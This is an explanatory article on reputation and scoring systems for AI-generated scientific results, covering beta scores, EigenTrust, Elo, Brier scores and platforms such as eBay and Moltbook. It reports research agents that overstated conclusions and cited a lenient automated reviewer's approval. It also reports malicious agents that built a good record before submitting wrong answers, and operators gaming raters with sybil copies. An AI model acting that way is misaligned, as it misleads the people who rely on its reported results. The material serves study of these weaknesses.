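# Reputation systems for AI-generated scientific results

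## What is a reputation system, and why would AI-generated science need one?

A reputation system collects evidence about how someone's past dealings turned out, condenses it into a score, and shows the score to strangers deciding whether to deal with that person. Online marketplaces made the idea familiar. On eBay, a buyer who has never met a seller sees a number beside the seller's name that sums up earlier buyers' reports. In a survey of such systems, Jøsang, Ismail and Boyd (2007) describe the basic idea as letting parties rate each other, for example after a transaction, and using the combined ratings to help others decide whether to transact.

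In science, the goods are results, and the producer is whoever or whatever gets the credit for a result. A producer may be a person, a laboratory or an AI research agent. The last of these is a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) with tools and instructions that carries out research, from single steps to whole papers, with little human help. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and could answer for it.

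A reputation system has four parts. It credits results to an identity, so that claims made months apart go into the same record. It gathers evidence about how those results fared. It uses a rule to combine the evidence into a score. The score has a consequence, such as a place in a ranking, access to a journal or laboratory, money, or a reader's attention. On eBay, the identity is a username, and the evidence is a rating of plus one, zero or minus one from each buyer who leaves one. The rule subtracts the negatives from the positives, and the consequence is that buyers use the score to choose sellers and sometimes pay more to those with higher scores.

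### One claim, from posting to score

Suppose a small company runs an agent called Tern that searches for new catalysts. Tern claims in a public repository that a certain nickel-iron oxide with a little cerium added will split water using less electricity than the standard catalyst. It attaches the simulation code and data. The repository files the claim under Tern's account, which also names the company and serves as the identity in the reputation system.

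Within hours, forty readers and other agents vote the claim up, and an automated reviewer gives it seven out of ten. Votes and reviews are opinion evidence, as are citations, because they record what others say about a result. In the second week, a graduate student reruns Tern's code on Tern's data and gets the same numbers. This reproduction is outcome evidence because the student tested the result itself. It doesn't settle much, since the simulation could run perfectly and still be a poor model of the real oxide. Four months later, a laboratory makes the oxide, measures it, and finds no advantage over the standard catalyst. Testing the same claim with new data is called replication, and here the claim fails the test.

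Now the rule. Say the repository counts replications and nothing else. Before this claim, laboratories had tested eight of Tern's results and six had held up, a score of 75 per cent. The score is now six out of nine, or 67 per cent. Had the repository counted votes instead, Tern's score would have gone up in the first week and stayed up. (A bare fraction is about the crudest rule available; for one thing, it gives six out of nine the same score as six hundred out of nine hundred.)

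The repository lists new claims in order of their producers' scores, so Tern's next claim appears further down the page. A laboratory with one free week then tests something else.

Tern's 67 per cent is an estimate of its reliability, the share of its results that hold up when someone checks them properly. It is only indirect evidence about the next oxide, because a third of the claims that laboratories tested were wrong, and even a producer with a poor record can post a correct claim. If the laboratory measures the oxide and the result contradicts Tern's claim, Tern's six earlier successes don't make the claim any more likely to be true.

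### Trust and reputation

People use "trust" and "reputation" almost interchangeably, but a score captures only reputation. In *Trust and Reputation Systems*, Jøsang (2007) describes trust as a directed relation in which one party trusts another for some purpose. He borrows a definition from the sociologist Diego Gambetta, in which trust is A's subjective probability that B will do something on which A's welfare depends. Reputation is what people in general think of B, and everyone in the community can see it. The two can differ, as in Jøsang's example, "I trust you despite your bad reputation." A chemist who has worked with Tern for a year and noticed that all its failures involved cerium may reasonably rely on its copper results whatever its public score. First-hand experience like this usually outweighs second-hand reports, but most readers of a repository have none, so they rely on the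 reports.

Trust is also limited in scope to particular tasks. In an example from Jøsang, Alice relies on Bob for childcare and Bob relies on Eric for car repairs, but it doesn't follow that Alice should trust Eric with either. Similarly, an agent's good record on catalysts is little reason to rely on its drug candidates.

Jøsang distinguishes reliability trust, the estimate of how likely something is to work, from decision trust, the willingness to depend on it in a particular situation. In his example, someone who thinks a fraying rope might snap will refuse to climb down it from a third-floor window in a fire drill, but will use it in a real fire, with the same opinion of the rope. A reputation score can inform reliability trust, but the decision to depend on a result also depends on the stakes. A laboratory choosing its next experiment might test a claim from a producer with a 30 per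 cent record, since a failure would waste only a week. A manufacturer about to order a tonne of the oxide should want a replication of that oxide, even if the producer has a 90 per cent record.

### Sorting producers, and giving them a reason to take care

Reputation helps strangers tell good producers from bad ones. It also gives producers an incentive to take care, because their future business depends on how today's results turn out. Jøsang and colleagues call this incentive a natural side effect of sharing ratings, but in a market full of strangers it may be the more valuable of the two benefits, because without it careful producers would get nothing in return for their extra effort.

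The incentive comes down to a small piece of arithmetic. Suppose Tern's operator can save an amount *c* by skipping a validation step. Skipping it raises the chance of a publicly exposed failure by *p*, and an exposed failure costs the operator future business worth *V* today. Taking care pays only if

*p* × *V* > *c*.

If a check costs $200 and skipping it adds a 10 per cent risk of losing $5,000 worth of business, the expected loss from skipping is $500, so the operator does the check. If only $1,000 worth of business is at stake, the expected loss is $100, and a purely self-interested operator skips it.

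Either factor on the left can fall to almost nothing. If nobody ever makes the oxide, *p* is zero and the producer loses nothing by being careless. *V* depends on the producer still being around, under the same name, when the failure comes to light. A company that can drop a bad name and start again under a new one (whitewashing) loses only the difference between an established producer's business and a newcomer's, which is close to nothing if the repository treats newcomers generously.

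So the incentive works only if the producer persists and has something to lose. The company behind Tern qualifies because it has customers and a bank balance, but the process that wrote the claim about the oxide may have stopped running minutes after posting it. Sorting, by contrast, requires only that Tern's past results resemble its future ones, whether or not anything in Tern responds to a falling score.

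### Production and checking

AI agents already write whole papers, but nobody can easily tell how good those papers usually are, so there is a case for scoring AI producers. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a pipeline of existing language models that proposes an idea, writes the code, runs the experiments, writes the manuscript and reviews it. In 2025, with the organisers' consent, the team submitted three of the system's manuscripts to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from an AI system, but not which ones. They scored one manuscript 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance, and the other two fell short. The team then withdrew the successful paper, as it had planned from the start.

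This is a thin track record. The workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions. If three ordinary papers each had an independent 70 per cent chance, at least one would be accepted 97 per cent of the time. Humans had also filtered the system's output at each stage. They submitted the three papers they thought best, according to *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), an account by Sakana AI, the Tokyo company that led the work. The organisers never ran the final meta-review, which could in theory have led to rejection, although they told the team that acceptance was very likely. The team itself judged that none of the three papers met the bar for the main conference.

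The price worried outsiders. In Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*, Jeff Clune, one of the system's developers, put the cost at about $140 for a paper that took 15 hours. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist who was not involved in the work, estimated that a graduate student might need a full semester to produce a first accepted workshop paper.

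A single acceptance is even less informative when papers are cheap to produce. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that a developer can submit many papers, announce the acceptances and keep quiet about the rest. A reputation system that logged every attempt under one identity would show how many attempts it took to get those acceptances. It still wouldn't make reviewers more consistent. The same paper cites experiments at NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference, in which two committees judged the same papers. The results suggest that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

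In their own method, they gave agents the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public, one question per agent, and had people who wrote those papers grade the results instead of using blind review. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far anyone can control them. The other was how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data a model for tables was trained on. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage and separate credits for computing. People fixed a software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable rewrite. The agents did all the research engineering, including literature reviews and hundreds of experiments.

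Both papers were clear rejections, with overall grades of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent on the detector project tried several signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". The agent's own final self-review had raised much the same objection. In both projects, agents typically responded to such criticism by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started over.

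The agents had supplied code to regenerate every result, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented data. A repository that awarded points for successful reproductions would have rated both papers highly, even though their conclusions did not follow from the evidence.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement of AI is near. Most of the same failures recurred when the detector project was repeated with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The grades describe mid-2026 agents on two hard questions and may not apply to newer models, which the team plans to test. The gap between running experiments competently and drawing sound conclusions from them matters for reputation because a reader sees the competence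 first.

Outside computing, checking a result is the slow step. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes agents as making ideas abundant and relatively easy to produce, while refutations stay "costly and slow". Chemists still have to test a promising catalyst in the lab, and cell lines need time to grow. The essay argues that the gap between proposing and validating is widening in most disciplines. Google DeepMind builds such agents, so it has an interest in presenting ideas as plentiful and laboratories as the constraint, but the point about cell lines holds regardless.

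One of the essay's cases shows how much work outcome evidence takes. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat scarring of the liver. He picked two candidates, and Co-Scientist, Google DeepMind's hypothesis-generating agent, picked three. Neither of his showed any benefit in live human liver cells, while two of the agent's blocked the scarring. The agent's record was therefore two out of three, and each result required a laboratory test. The company chose this case to illustrate success, so it is a poor guide to how often the agent is right.

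When tests are scarce, a reliable score helps decide which claims to test. Suppose a laboratory can test ten claims, and two agents have posted fifty each. One agent is right 60 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. On average, ten claims picked at random from the hundred would include 3.5 correct ones, while ten from the better agent would include six. Funders face a similar choice. The essay reports a suggestion that they rely less on the written application and more on the applicant's track record, along with the objection that this favours people who already have one.

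An outcome-based score is meant to help decide which results to test, but it depends on the results of those same tests. In mathematics, a computer can verify a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, so a reader who wants to know whether the proof is correct hardly needs its author's record. In materials science or biology, the record would be much more useful, but it accumulates slowly. Opinion evidence is a tempting substitute because it comes much faster, but it can be lenient. Lu and colleagues built an automated reviewer that predicts conference decisions about as well as human reviewers do on one overall measure of accuracy, yet it recommended accepting roughly half of the 2025 papers that the conference had rejected. In a study by Kirgis and colleagues, two agents consulted several automated reviewers. The most lenient reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both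 agents cited that recommendation in their final reports.

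## How is a track record turned into a score?

The repository scored Tern by the fraction of its tested results that held up. By that measure, an agent with one success in one test scores 100 per cent and ranks above an agent with 990 successes in 1,000 tests. Better methods combine outcome counts with a prior, pass trust along a network of raters, rank producers by pairwise comparison, or score the confidence that producers state in their own claims.

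### Counting with a prior

The simplest repair is to credit every producer with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before any real evidence arrives. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, built a rule for online trade on this idea. For a producer with *r* successes and *s* failures,

score = (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2).

A newcomer scores 0.5, and one success raises that only to 0.67. Tern's six successes out of nine results give it a score of 0.64, while 600 out of 900 would give 0.67, because the two imaginary results added to each record matter less as real results accumulate.

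Two more example agents, Heron and Plover, show how the prior can change a ranking. Laboratories have upheld nine of the ten Heron results they tested and 850 of the 1,000 Plover results. Heron leads on the raw fractions, 0.90 to 0.85. With the prior, Heron gets 10/12, or 0.833, and Plover gets 851/1,002, or 0.849, so Plover leads.

The formula comes from Bayesian statistics. A producer's reliability is treated as an unknown number *x* between 0 and 1, with every value equally plausible at the start. After *r* successes and *s* failures, the plausibility of each value is proportional to *x*^*r* × (1 − *x*)^*s*. These plausibilities form a curve called a beta distribution, and the score is its average. The curve generally narrows as evidence accumulates. For Heron, 90 per cent of the curve lies between 0.64 and 0.97, and for Plover between 0.83 and 0.87. Heron has the lower score but a 51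 per cent chance of being the more reliable of the two. If a repository published only the scores, readers would not see how far Heron's could move after a few more tests.

Starting everyone at 0.5 is too generous in some fields. If only one new claim in ten holds up, the repository could start producers with 0.2 of a success and 1.8 failures, which gives newcomers a score of 0.1 and Heron 0.77. A starting score of 0.5 also encourages whitewashing, because an agent with three successes in ten scores 0.33 and can get back to 0.5 by taking a new identity. Jøsang and Ismail avoid this problem by assuming that nobody can change identity.

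The counts of successes and failures don't have to be whole numbers. A buyer who was half satisfied can report 0.5 successes and 0.5 failures, and a report on an expensive purchase can carry more weight than one on a cheap purchase. A repository could likewise give a large replication three times the weight of a small one.

This arithmetic assumes that the tests are independent and that each has the same chance of success. That assumption fails if laboratories test only an agent's most promising claims, since the score then describes only those claims. It also fails if twenty of Tern's results depend on one faulty simulation. The fault affects all of them, but the formula counts them as twenty separate pieces of evidence.

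The formula works on any yes-or-no event, so a score's meaning depends on which events someone chose to count. Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, proposes beta scores for AI agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. A success there is an accepted contribution or a vote on the winning side, so the score predicts how often an agent will agree with its peers, which is not the same as how often it is right. (The h-index, a citation measure for researchers, likewise counts opinion evidence.)

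*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), a study of negotiating AI agents, uses a language model to count each counterpart's good and bad moves in the transcript and cite the rounds where they occurred. Ordinary code then computes the beta score from those counts. This prevents arithmetic errors by the model, but any bias in its counts still affects the score.

### Letting old results fade

An operator can replace an agent's language model, and the agent's old results then come from a different system. For producers whose behaviour changes, Jøsang and Ismail add a forgetting factor, λ, between 0 and 1. Each time a new result arrives, the rule multiplies both old totals by λ and then adds the new result. With λ at 0.9, a result from ten tests ago counts about a third as much as a new one.

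One of their examples is a producer that succeeds 25 times in a row and then fails 25 times in a row. Its beta score goes like this:

| | After 25 successes | After 5 failures | After 25 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing forgotten (λ = 1) | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| λ = 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.14 |

A reader who relied on the plain count would still give the producer even odds after 25 straight failures.

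Forgetting discards evidence, though. With λ at 0.9, no record can count for more than ten results, so Plover's thousand tests count as ten and its score averages about 0.79 instead of 0.849. Even a producer that never fails a test can't score above 0.92. With λ at 0.99, the limit is a hundred results and Plover's score averages 0.84. The right λ depends on how fast the producer changes, which a repository can't learn from the formula.

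This version discounts old evidence only when new feedback comes in, so an agent that stops publishing keeps its score and all the evidence behind it. Johnson instead reduces all evidence over time, including the imaginary results. An idle agent's score then stays the same while the evidence behind it shrinks, so the next result changes the score more. In Johnson's simulation, the evidence halves about every 69 rounds. If Heron went idle for that long, its score would still be 0.833, but one new failure would lower it to 0.71 instead of 0.77. After 230 idle rounds, Heron would still show 0.833, but with less evidence than the two imaginary results every newcomer starts with. A repository using this rule should therefore publish the amount of evidence next to the score.

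### Trust passed along a network

Counting works well if someone dependable reports the outcomes. In an open repository, where other agents do much of the checking, readers also need to know how far to trust the reports. Jøsang and Ismail discount each report according to the rater's own record. A favourable report from a rater with no record counts for nothing, one from a rater with three good marks and no bad ones counts for half, and one from a rater with a thousand good marks counts almost in full. But the rater's record depends on reports by other raters, whose records depend on still others.

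EigenTrust deals with the whole circle at once. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed it for file-sharing networks, where malicious users answered almost any request with a fake file. Each member takes its good experiences with every other member and subtracts the bad ones. The rule turns negative totals into zeros and divides what remains by its sum, so that the ratings any one member gives out add up to one. Nobody can gain influence by giving a friend a rating of a million. The rule then repeats one step until the numbers stop changing:

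**t** = (1 − *a*) **C′t** + *a***p**.

Here **t** lists how much trust each member holds. **C** is the table of who trusts whom, with one row for each rater, and **C′** is its transpose, with rows and columns swapped. The swap lets the formula add up the ratings each member receives, weighted by the trust of whoever gave them. The list **p** divides a fixed share of trust, *a*, among a few pre-trusted members.

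Suppose Tern, Heron and Plover rerun one another's results. Tern has had good experiences with Plover and mostly bad ones with Heron, so it gives Plover 1 and Heron 0. Plover is three points up on Tern and one on Heron, so it gives them 0.75 and 0.25. Heron rates both equally, at 0.5 each. The repository runs Plover itself and pre-trusts it alone, with *a* at 0.2. The three equations are

Tern = 0.8 × (0.75 × Plover + 0.5 × Heron)

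Heron = 0.8 × 0.25 × Plover

Plover = 0.8 × (Tern + 0.5 × Heron) + 0.2.

Start with a third each and put the numbers through the equations again and again:

| Round | Tern | Heron | Plover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.067 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.387 | 0.120 | 0.493 |
| 3 | 0.344 | 0.099 | 0.557 |
| Settled | 0.362 | 0.106 | 0.532 |

Heron's beta score is much higher than Tern's (0.83 against 0.64), but its final trust score is less than a third of Tern's. This is because Tern assigns no trust to Heron, and Plover, whose ratings carry the most weight, rates Tern higher than Heron.

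The pre-trusted list **p** is mainly meant to break up groups that praise one another. Suppose Tern and Heron now rate only each other, and Plover trusts neither. The rule treats a member that trusts nobody as trusting the pre-trusted list, so Plover's trust returns to Plover. Without the fixed share (*a* = 0), Tern and Heron would pass their two thirds of the trust back and forth indefinitely. With *a* = 0.2, a fifth of the pair's trust moves to Plover each round, so the pair holds 7 per cent of all trust after ten rounds and its share approaches zero.

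But if Plover is fooled and keeps rating Tern and Heron as before, the colluding pair ends up with 80 per cent of all trust. Kamvar and colleagues therefore warn that no pre-trusted member may belong to a malicious group, and suggest keeping the list very short, for example by limiting it to the network's designers. They leave open how best to choose the members.

They also acknowledge that turning negative values into zeros makes Tern's bad experience with Heron look the same as no experience, and that trust values are only relative. If every agent in the network became half as reliable but the ratings kept their proportions, no trust value would change.

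In simulations where malicious members acted on their own, fake files were only around 10 per cent of downloads even when those members made up as much as 70 per cent of the network. Most of the fake downloads happened because good members made mistakes. Another simulation had twenty honest members and no malicious ones. When everyone downloaded from the most trusted member available, one member eventually served nearly every request it could answer. It was a different member in each run, because early luck decided the ranking. Choosing members in proportion to their trust, with a 10 per cent chance reserved for those with none, spread the load and gave newcomers a chance to earn trust. A laboratory that always tests the top-ranked agent's claims would likewise let early luck decide its ranking.

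EigenTrust also assumes that members who provide good files give honest ratings. In one of the simulated attacks, some malicious members exploit this by uploading only genuine files and using the trust they earn to promote accomplices. The assumption can also fail for honest agents, since a good chemist may be too lenient when judging others' work. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) therefore has each agent keep separate beta scores for a peer's own work and for its credibility when it reports on others. *TrustFlow* (2026) splits trust by topic instead, because a single number can't represent an agent that is expert in both medicine and data science.

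Some variants have no common ranking. EigenKarma, a prototype that volunteers built for online forums, calculates trust separately for each user from that user's own upvotes. Each user is in effect the only member of their own pre-trusted list, so votes from people they don't trust have no effect on what they see, however many there are. However, newcomers whom nobody has upvoted stay out of sight, and like-minded readers may see only one another's work. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) cites earlier research that describes the choice between global and personal scores as a tradeoff between the tyranny of the majority and echo chambers.

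### Winning comparisons

It is often easier to say which of two papers is better than to give either a mark. Elo ratings, which come from chess, turn many such judgements into a ranking. If A and B have ratings *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub>, the rule expects A to win with probability

*E*<sub>A</sub> = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400)).

After the comparison, A's rating becomes

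*R*<sub>A</sub> + *K* × (*S*<sub>A</sub> − *E*<sub>A</sub>),

where *S*<sub>A</sub> is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and *K* sets how far one comparison can move a rating. Say Plover stands at 1600, Tern at 1400, and *K* is 32. Plover's expected chance of winning is 0.76. If it wins, it gains 7.7 points, and if it loses, it drops 24.3. Tern's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction.

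*SciArena* (2025), which describes a platform for comparing language models on questions about scientific literature, points out that these running updates depend on the order of the comparisons. If two agents both start at 1500 and each beats the other once, the one that wins second finishes about three points ahead.

TrueSkill, a relative of Elo used in online gaming, tracks both an estimate of each player's skill and how uncertain that estimate is. A surprising win therefore changes a newcomer's rating much more than a veteran's, just as one more test changes Heron's beta score more than Plover's.

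Neither system shows how often any producer is right. For example, a repository might compare agents by testing a claim from each and declaring a winner when exactly one claim holds up. If two agents are right 95 and 80 per cent of the time, the better one wins 83 per cent of the decided comparisons, and their Elo ratings settle 271 points apart. Two agents in another field that are right 20 and 5 per cent of the time would produce the same win rate and the same gap, so a reader who sees only the ratings can't tell whether the better agent in a pair is right 95 per cent of the time or 20 per cent.

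In AI-generated science, a language model usually picks the winner of each comparison, so the rating rests on opinion. *LigBench* (2026) rates a new research idea by having a model compare it with related papers, drawn from 11,164 submitted to machine-learning conferences. Google's Co-Scientist runs a tournament among its own hypotheses, with another part of the same system as judge. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) found that ratings across 203 research goals rose as the system used more computing time, but because the system judges itself, this is weak evidence of better science. Some more independent support, though still opinion, came from human experts, who rated Co-Scientist's hypotheses highest for novelty and impact on 11 problems without knowing which system had produced each hypothesis.

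A larger contest, hosted by the Autonomous Policy Evaluation project, compares AI-written economics papers with published ones. *Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026) describes the project as an open platform from the Social Catalyst Lab at the University of Zurich. According to a catalogue entry on *Project APE*, the published papers come from two peer-reviewed economics journals, a small Gemini model acts as judge, and TrueSkill produces the ranking. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) compares that ranking with separate measures of quality. Rank correlated at 0.40 with how well a paper carried out its study but at only 0.22 with the quality of its idea, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Combining the two measures gave 0.42. The paper attributes the difference to judges seeing the data work, robustness tables and writing, which reflect execution more directly than the worth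 of the question.

### Scoring stated confidence

A producer usually knows something about which of its claims are shaky. A repository can use that knowledge by asking for a probability with each claim and later checking it against the outcome. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the average of

(stated probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the claim held up and 0 if it failed. Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and a producer that always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

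Suppose an agent is right 60 per cent of the time but always claims 90 per cent confidence. Six claims in ten each receive a penalty of 0.1², or 0.01, and the other four each receive 0.9², or 0.81, for an average of 0.33. That is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always claiming 50 per cent. If it claimed 60 per cent, six claims in ten would receive 0.16 and four would receive 0.36, for an average of 0.24. Its results would be no better, but readers would know better how far to rely on them.

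The improvement is no accident. For an agent that is right with probability *q* and always states *f*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*f* − *q*)².

What the agent says doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only if *f* equals *q*. A proper scoring rule is one that gives the best expected score for stating one's true belief. A producer is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match the outcomes, so that about 70 per cent of its "70 per cent" claims hold up.

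Calibration alone doesn't help much in choosing among an agent's claims. The agent that says 60 per cent every time doesn't indicate which 40 per cent will fail. Suppose another agent is also right 60 per cent of the time overall, but sorts its claims into two equal piles, giving 90 per cent to each claim in one and 30 per cent to each claim in the other. If the claims prove right at those rates, its Brier score is 0.15, and a laboratory can choose its next experiment from the first pile.

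However, a good Brier score doesn't show that an agent's work is useful. An agent could submit many hopeless claims, label each one 2 per cent likely, and be right about those odds. Its Brier score would be 0.02, far better than that of any agent above, even though its honest forecasts would be almost useless. A milder version of this problem arises when claims differ in difficulty, because an agent that sticks to safe claims can get a better score than an equally honest one working on hard questions. Brier scores are therefore fairest for comparing producers that have forecast the same claims.

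The rule also needs outcomes, so it is limited by the same shortage of tests that slows down beta scores. Where no outcomes are available, peer-prediction methods use proper scoring rules to score each rater's report against other raters' reports. In theory, if everyone else reports honestly, a rater does best by reporting honestly too. Prost notes that these methods assume raters don't collude. Johnson adds that they need assumptions about raters' beliefs that may fail for language models, because their training data overlap heavily.

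### Choosing between the rules

Designers can combine these rules if they put the scores on comparable scales. Johnson sets an agent's voting weight to a weighted average of its beta score and its EigenTrust value. EigenTrust values add up to one across the population, so they average 0.01 among a hundred agents, and the beta score will dominate the average unless the designer rescales them. In Johnson's simulation of a hundred agents, weighting votes by reputation raised the protocol's precision by 3.2 percentage points under moderate adversity and by 6.9 under stress. Prost ranks producers by the lowest of several signals instead of averaging them.

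Whatever the scoring formula, a track record is a poor guide to a producer that changes its behaviour on purpose. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with groups of agents that debated mathematics problems and pooled their answers, which some methods weighted by reputation. In some attacks, malicious agents answered honestly until they had a good record, then submitted wrong answers. The MiniRep method evaluates each new answer on its content as well as the agent's history. Averaged over all the attacks, it got 62 per cent of the problems right, against 54 per cent for the best of seven rival methods, which included beta scores, EigenTrust and TrueSkill. MiniRep's designers chose the attacks, so the margin may not hold for others.

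Of the four kinds of rule, only the beta score estimates reliability, and then only if someone feeds it outcome evidence.

| Rule | What it needs | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Beta score | Successes and failures from tests of the producer's results | How often do this producer's results hold up? |
| EigenTrust | Members' ratings of one another, and a pre-trusted list | How much do the members trust this producer, if trusted members' opinions count for more? |
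| Elo, TrueSkill | Winners of many pairwise comparisons | Which of two producers is likelier to win the next comparison? |
| Brier score | A stated probability for each claim, and its outcome | How close do this producer's stated probabilities come to the outcomes? |

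## What have reputation scores done on online platforms?

eBay has used a simpler rule than any of these since the 1990s, so economists have had time to measure its effects. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The Value of Reputation on eBay*, ran a field experiment with an established dealer in vintage postcards. He sold matched lots, some under his usual name with its long record of praise and some under new names. The same person ran all the accounts, but buyers were willing to pay 8.1 per cent more under the established name, or about $1.60 on a $20 lot.

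An established seller who whitewashes gives up roughly that premium. In a second experiment, the dealer sold under new names, some with one or two negative ratings and some with none, and buyers paid the same either way. A newcomer with a complaint or two therefore had little reason to change names.

eBay's score was less useful for spotting bad sellers, since hardly anyone complained. In *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions* (2002), Resnick and Zeckhauser found that buyers left feedback on about half of their purchases, and that about 99 per cent of it was positive. Past feedback did help to predict future trouble, but the net total that eBay displayed was far from the best predictor available. A seller with 1,000 positives and 50 negatives has a net total of 950, which beats a seller with 900 positives and no complaints at all.

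The silence was partly due to fear of retaliation. Buyers and sellers rated each other, so a buyer who complained risked a negative rating in return. Resnick and Zeckhauser found that the two sides' ratings matched closely, as they would if people returned both praise and criticism in kind. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers negative or neutral ratings. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, found that buyers' satisfaction then rose, especially with sellers who had been rated poorly before. Sellers did not leave the site any faster, so the more honest ratings had raised satisfaction mainly by getting existing sellers to behave better.

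Many unhappy buyers leave no rating. In *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (2015), Nosko and Tadelis account for this by dividing a seller's positive ratings by all its sales. Suppose two sellers have made 100 sales each and have no negative ratings, but one has 70 positives and the other 40. eBay would show both as 100 per cent positive, while their scores on the new measure would be 70 and 40 per cent. When eBay ranked sellers with better scores on this measure higher in some buyers' search results, those buyers were more likely to buy on eBay again. A repository of scientific claims has the same problem if laboratories try a result without success and don't report it.

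### Votes, surviving text and agreement between camps

eBay's raters have at least bought something. On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, people vote on answers they may never have tried. Under the site's long-standing rules, an up-vote on an answer earns its author 10 points and a down-vote takes away 2. The author earns 15 more if the person who asked the question marks the answer as accepted. Casting a down-vote on an answer also costs the voter 1 point, to discourage careless or spiteful voting.

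Under these rules, voters lose nothing by praising an answer and lose a little reputation by criticizing one. An answer with ten up-votes and forty down-votes still earns its author 20 points, so the total reflects how much someone has posted as well as how good it was. Acceptance is the closest thing to evidence that an answer works, because the asker has often run the code, but code that works for one person can still contain a security hole. The site makes fake accounts harder to use by requiring 15 points to vote up and 125 to vote down, and by capping gains from votes at 200 points a day. The system relies on plausible answers taking some effort to write, and when that stopped being true in late 2022, the site banned AI-generated answers.

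WikiTrust, a tool for Wikipedia, based authors' reputations on how their edits fared instead of on votes. Adler and de Alfaro (2007) described the method in *A Content-Driven Reputation System for the Wikipedia*. Authors gained reputation when later editors kept their text, and lost it when editors soon undid their changes. The program measured how much each revision differed from the last, so an author got partial credit if half of a paragraph survived. The later editors' reputations mattered too. A new sentence from an unknown author appeared on an orange background, which faded as editors with high reputations revised the page and left the sentence unchanged.

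WikiTrust based authors' reputations on whether their changes survived later edits, so editors produced the evidence through their ordinary work and didn't have to rate anyone. In tests on the Italian and French Wikipedias, human readers judged changes by low-reputation authors to be poor more often than average, and those changes were also more likely to disappear later. But survival measures consensus rather than accuracy. An author who works on disputed articles loses points because of other people's disputes, while a false sentence on a page that nobody reads can last for years. The WikiTrust server was offline by 2017.

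Community Notes, on the social network X, looks for a particular kind of consensus. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. A note appears in public only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. The program doesn't ask raters about their politics. It infers their viewpoints from their past ratings, by fitting this model:

predicted rating = μ + *i*<sub>rater</sub> + *i*<sub>note</sub> + *f*<sub>rater</sub> × *f*<sub>note</sub>.

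The first two terms account for the average rating and how generous this rater is. The last term is large when the rater's viewpoint matches the note's. The remaining term, *i*<sub>note</sub>, is the helpfulness that shared viewpoints can't explain, and it determines whether the note appears.

Suppose raters fall into two camps, with viewpoints of −1 and +1, and leave the first two terms at zero. Ninety people from the first camp call a note helpful (1) and ten from the second call it unhelpful (0). The plain average is 0.9. The model fits these ratings with *f*<sub>note</sub> at −0.5 and *i*<sub>note</sub> at 0.5. If another 900 people from the first camp join in, the average climbs to 0.99, but *i*<sub>note</sub> stays at 0.5. A second note that 80 per cent of each camp finds helpful scores 0.8 and ranks higher. (The working version also pulls all these numbers towards zero, so that a handful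 of ratings can't produce an extreme score.)

This method has some promise for AI raters. A thousand copies of one agent would presumably rate alike, so the model would place them in one camp, where additional raters have little effect. An operator who knew the method could avoid this by giving half the copies a history of disagreeing with the other half. The method also hides correct notes when the camps disagree about them, which would be a serious fault in a scientific field divided over a true result.

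### Karma on Moltbook

AI agents got their own voting system in January 2026 with Moltbook, a Reddit-style discussion site where agents post, comment and vote while people may only watch. Each up-vote adds one to the author's score, called karma, and each down-vote subtracts one (Wieczorek, 2026, *How do AI agents talk about science and research?*).

Within 72 hours the site claimed 1.5 million registered agents. Researchers at the security company Wiz traced them to about 17,000 human owners, according to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research*, a review of the early evidence by Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026). That is an average of 88 agents each. The site did not limit the rate of sign-ups, and one researcher showed that a single agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts. An owner with the average 88 agents could have had each one vote for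 a post by each of the others, giving every agent 87 points without any outside votes.

On Moltbook, karma determined which posts agents saw first. Weidener and colleagues cite Riegler and Gautam's analysis of 19,802 posts from the first three days, which found that karma had made cryptocurrency promotions and anti-human manifestos prominent. Cryptocurrency activity made up 19.3 per cent of all content. Agents may have voted for such posts themselves, so this doesn't show that owners rigged the votes. Weidener and colleagues also built ClawdLab, a rival platform for research agents, so they have an interest in Moltbook's failures.

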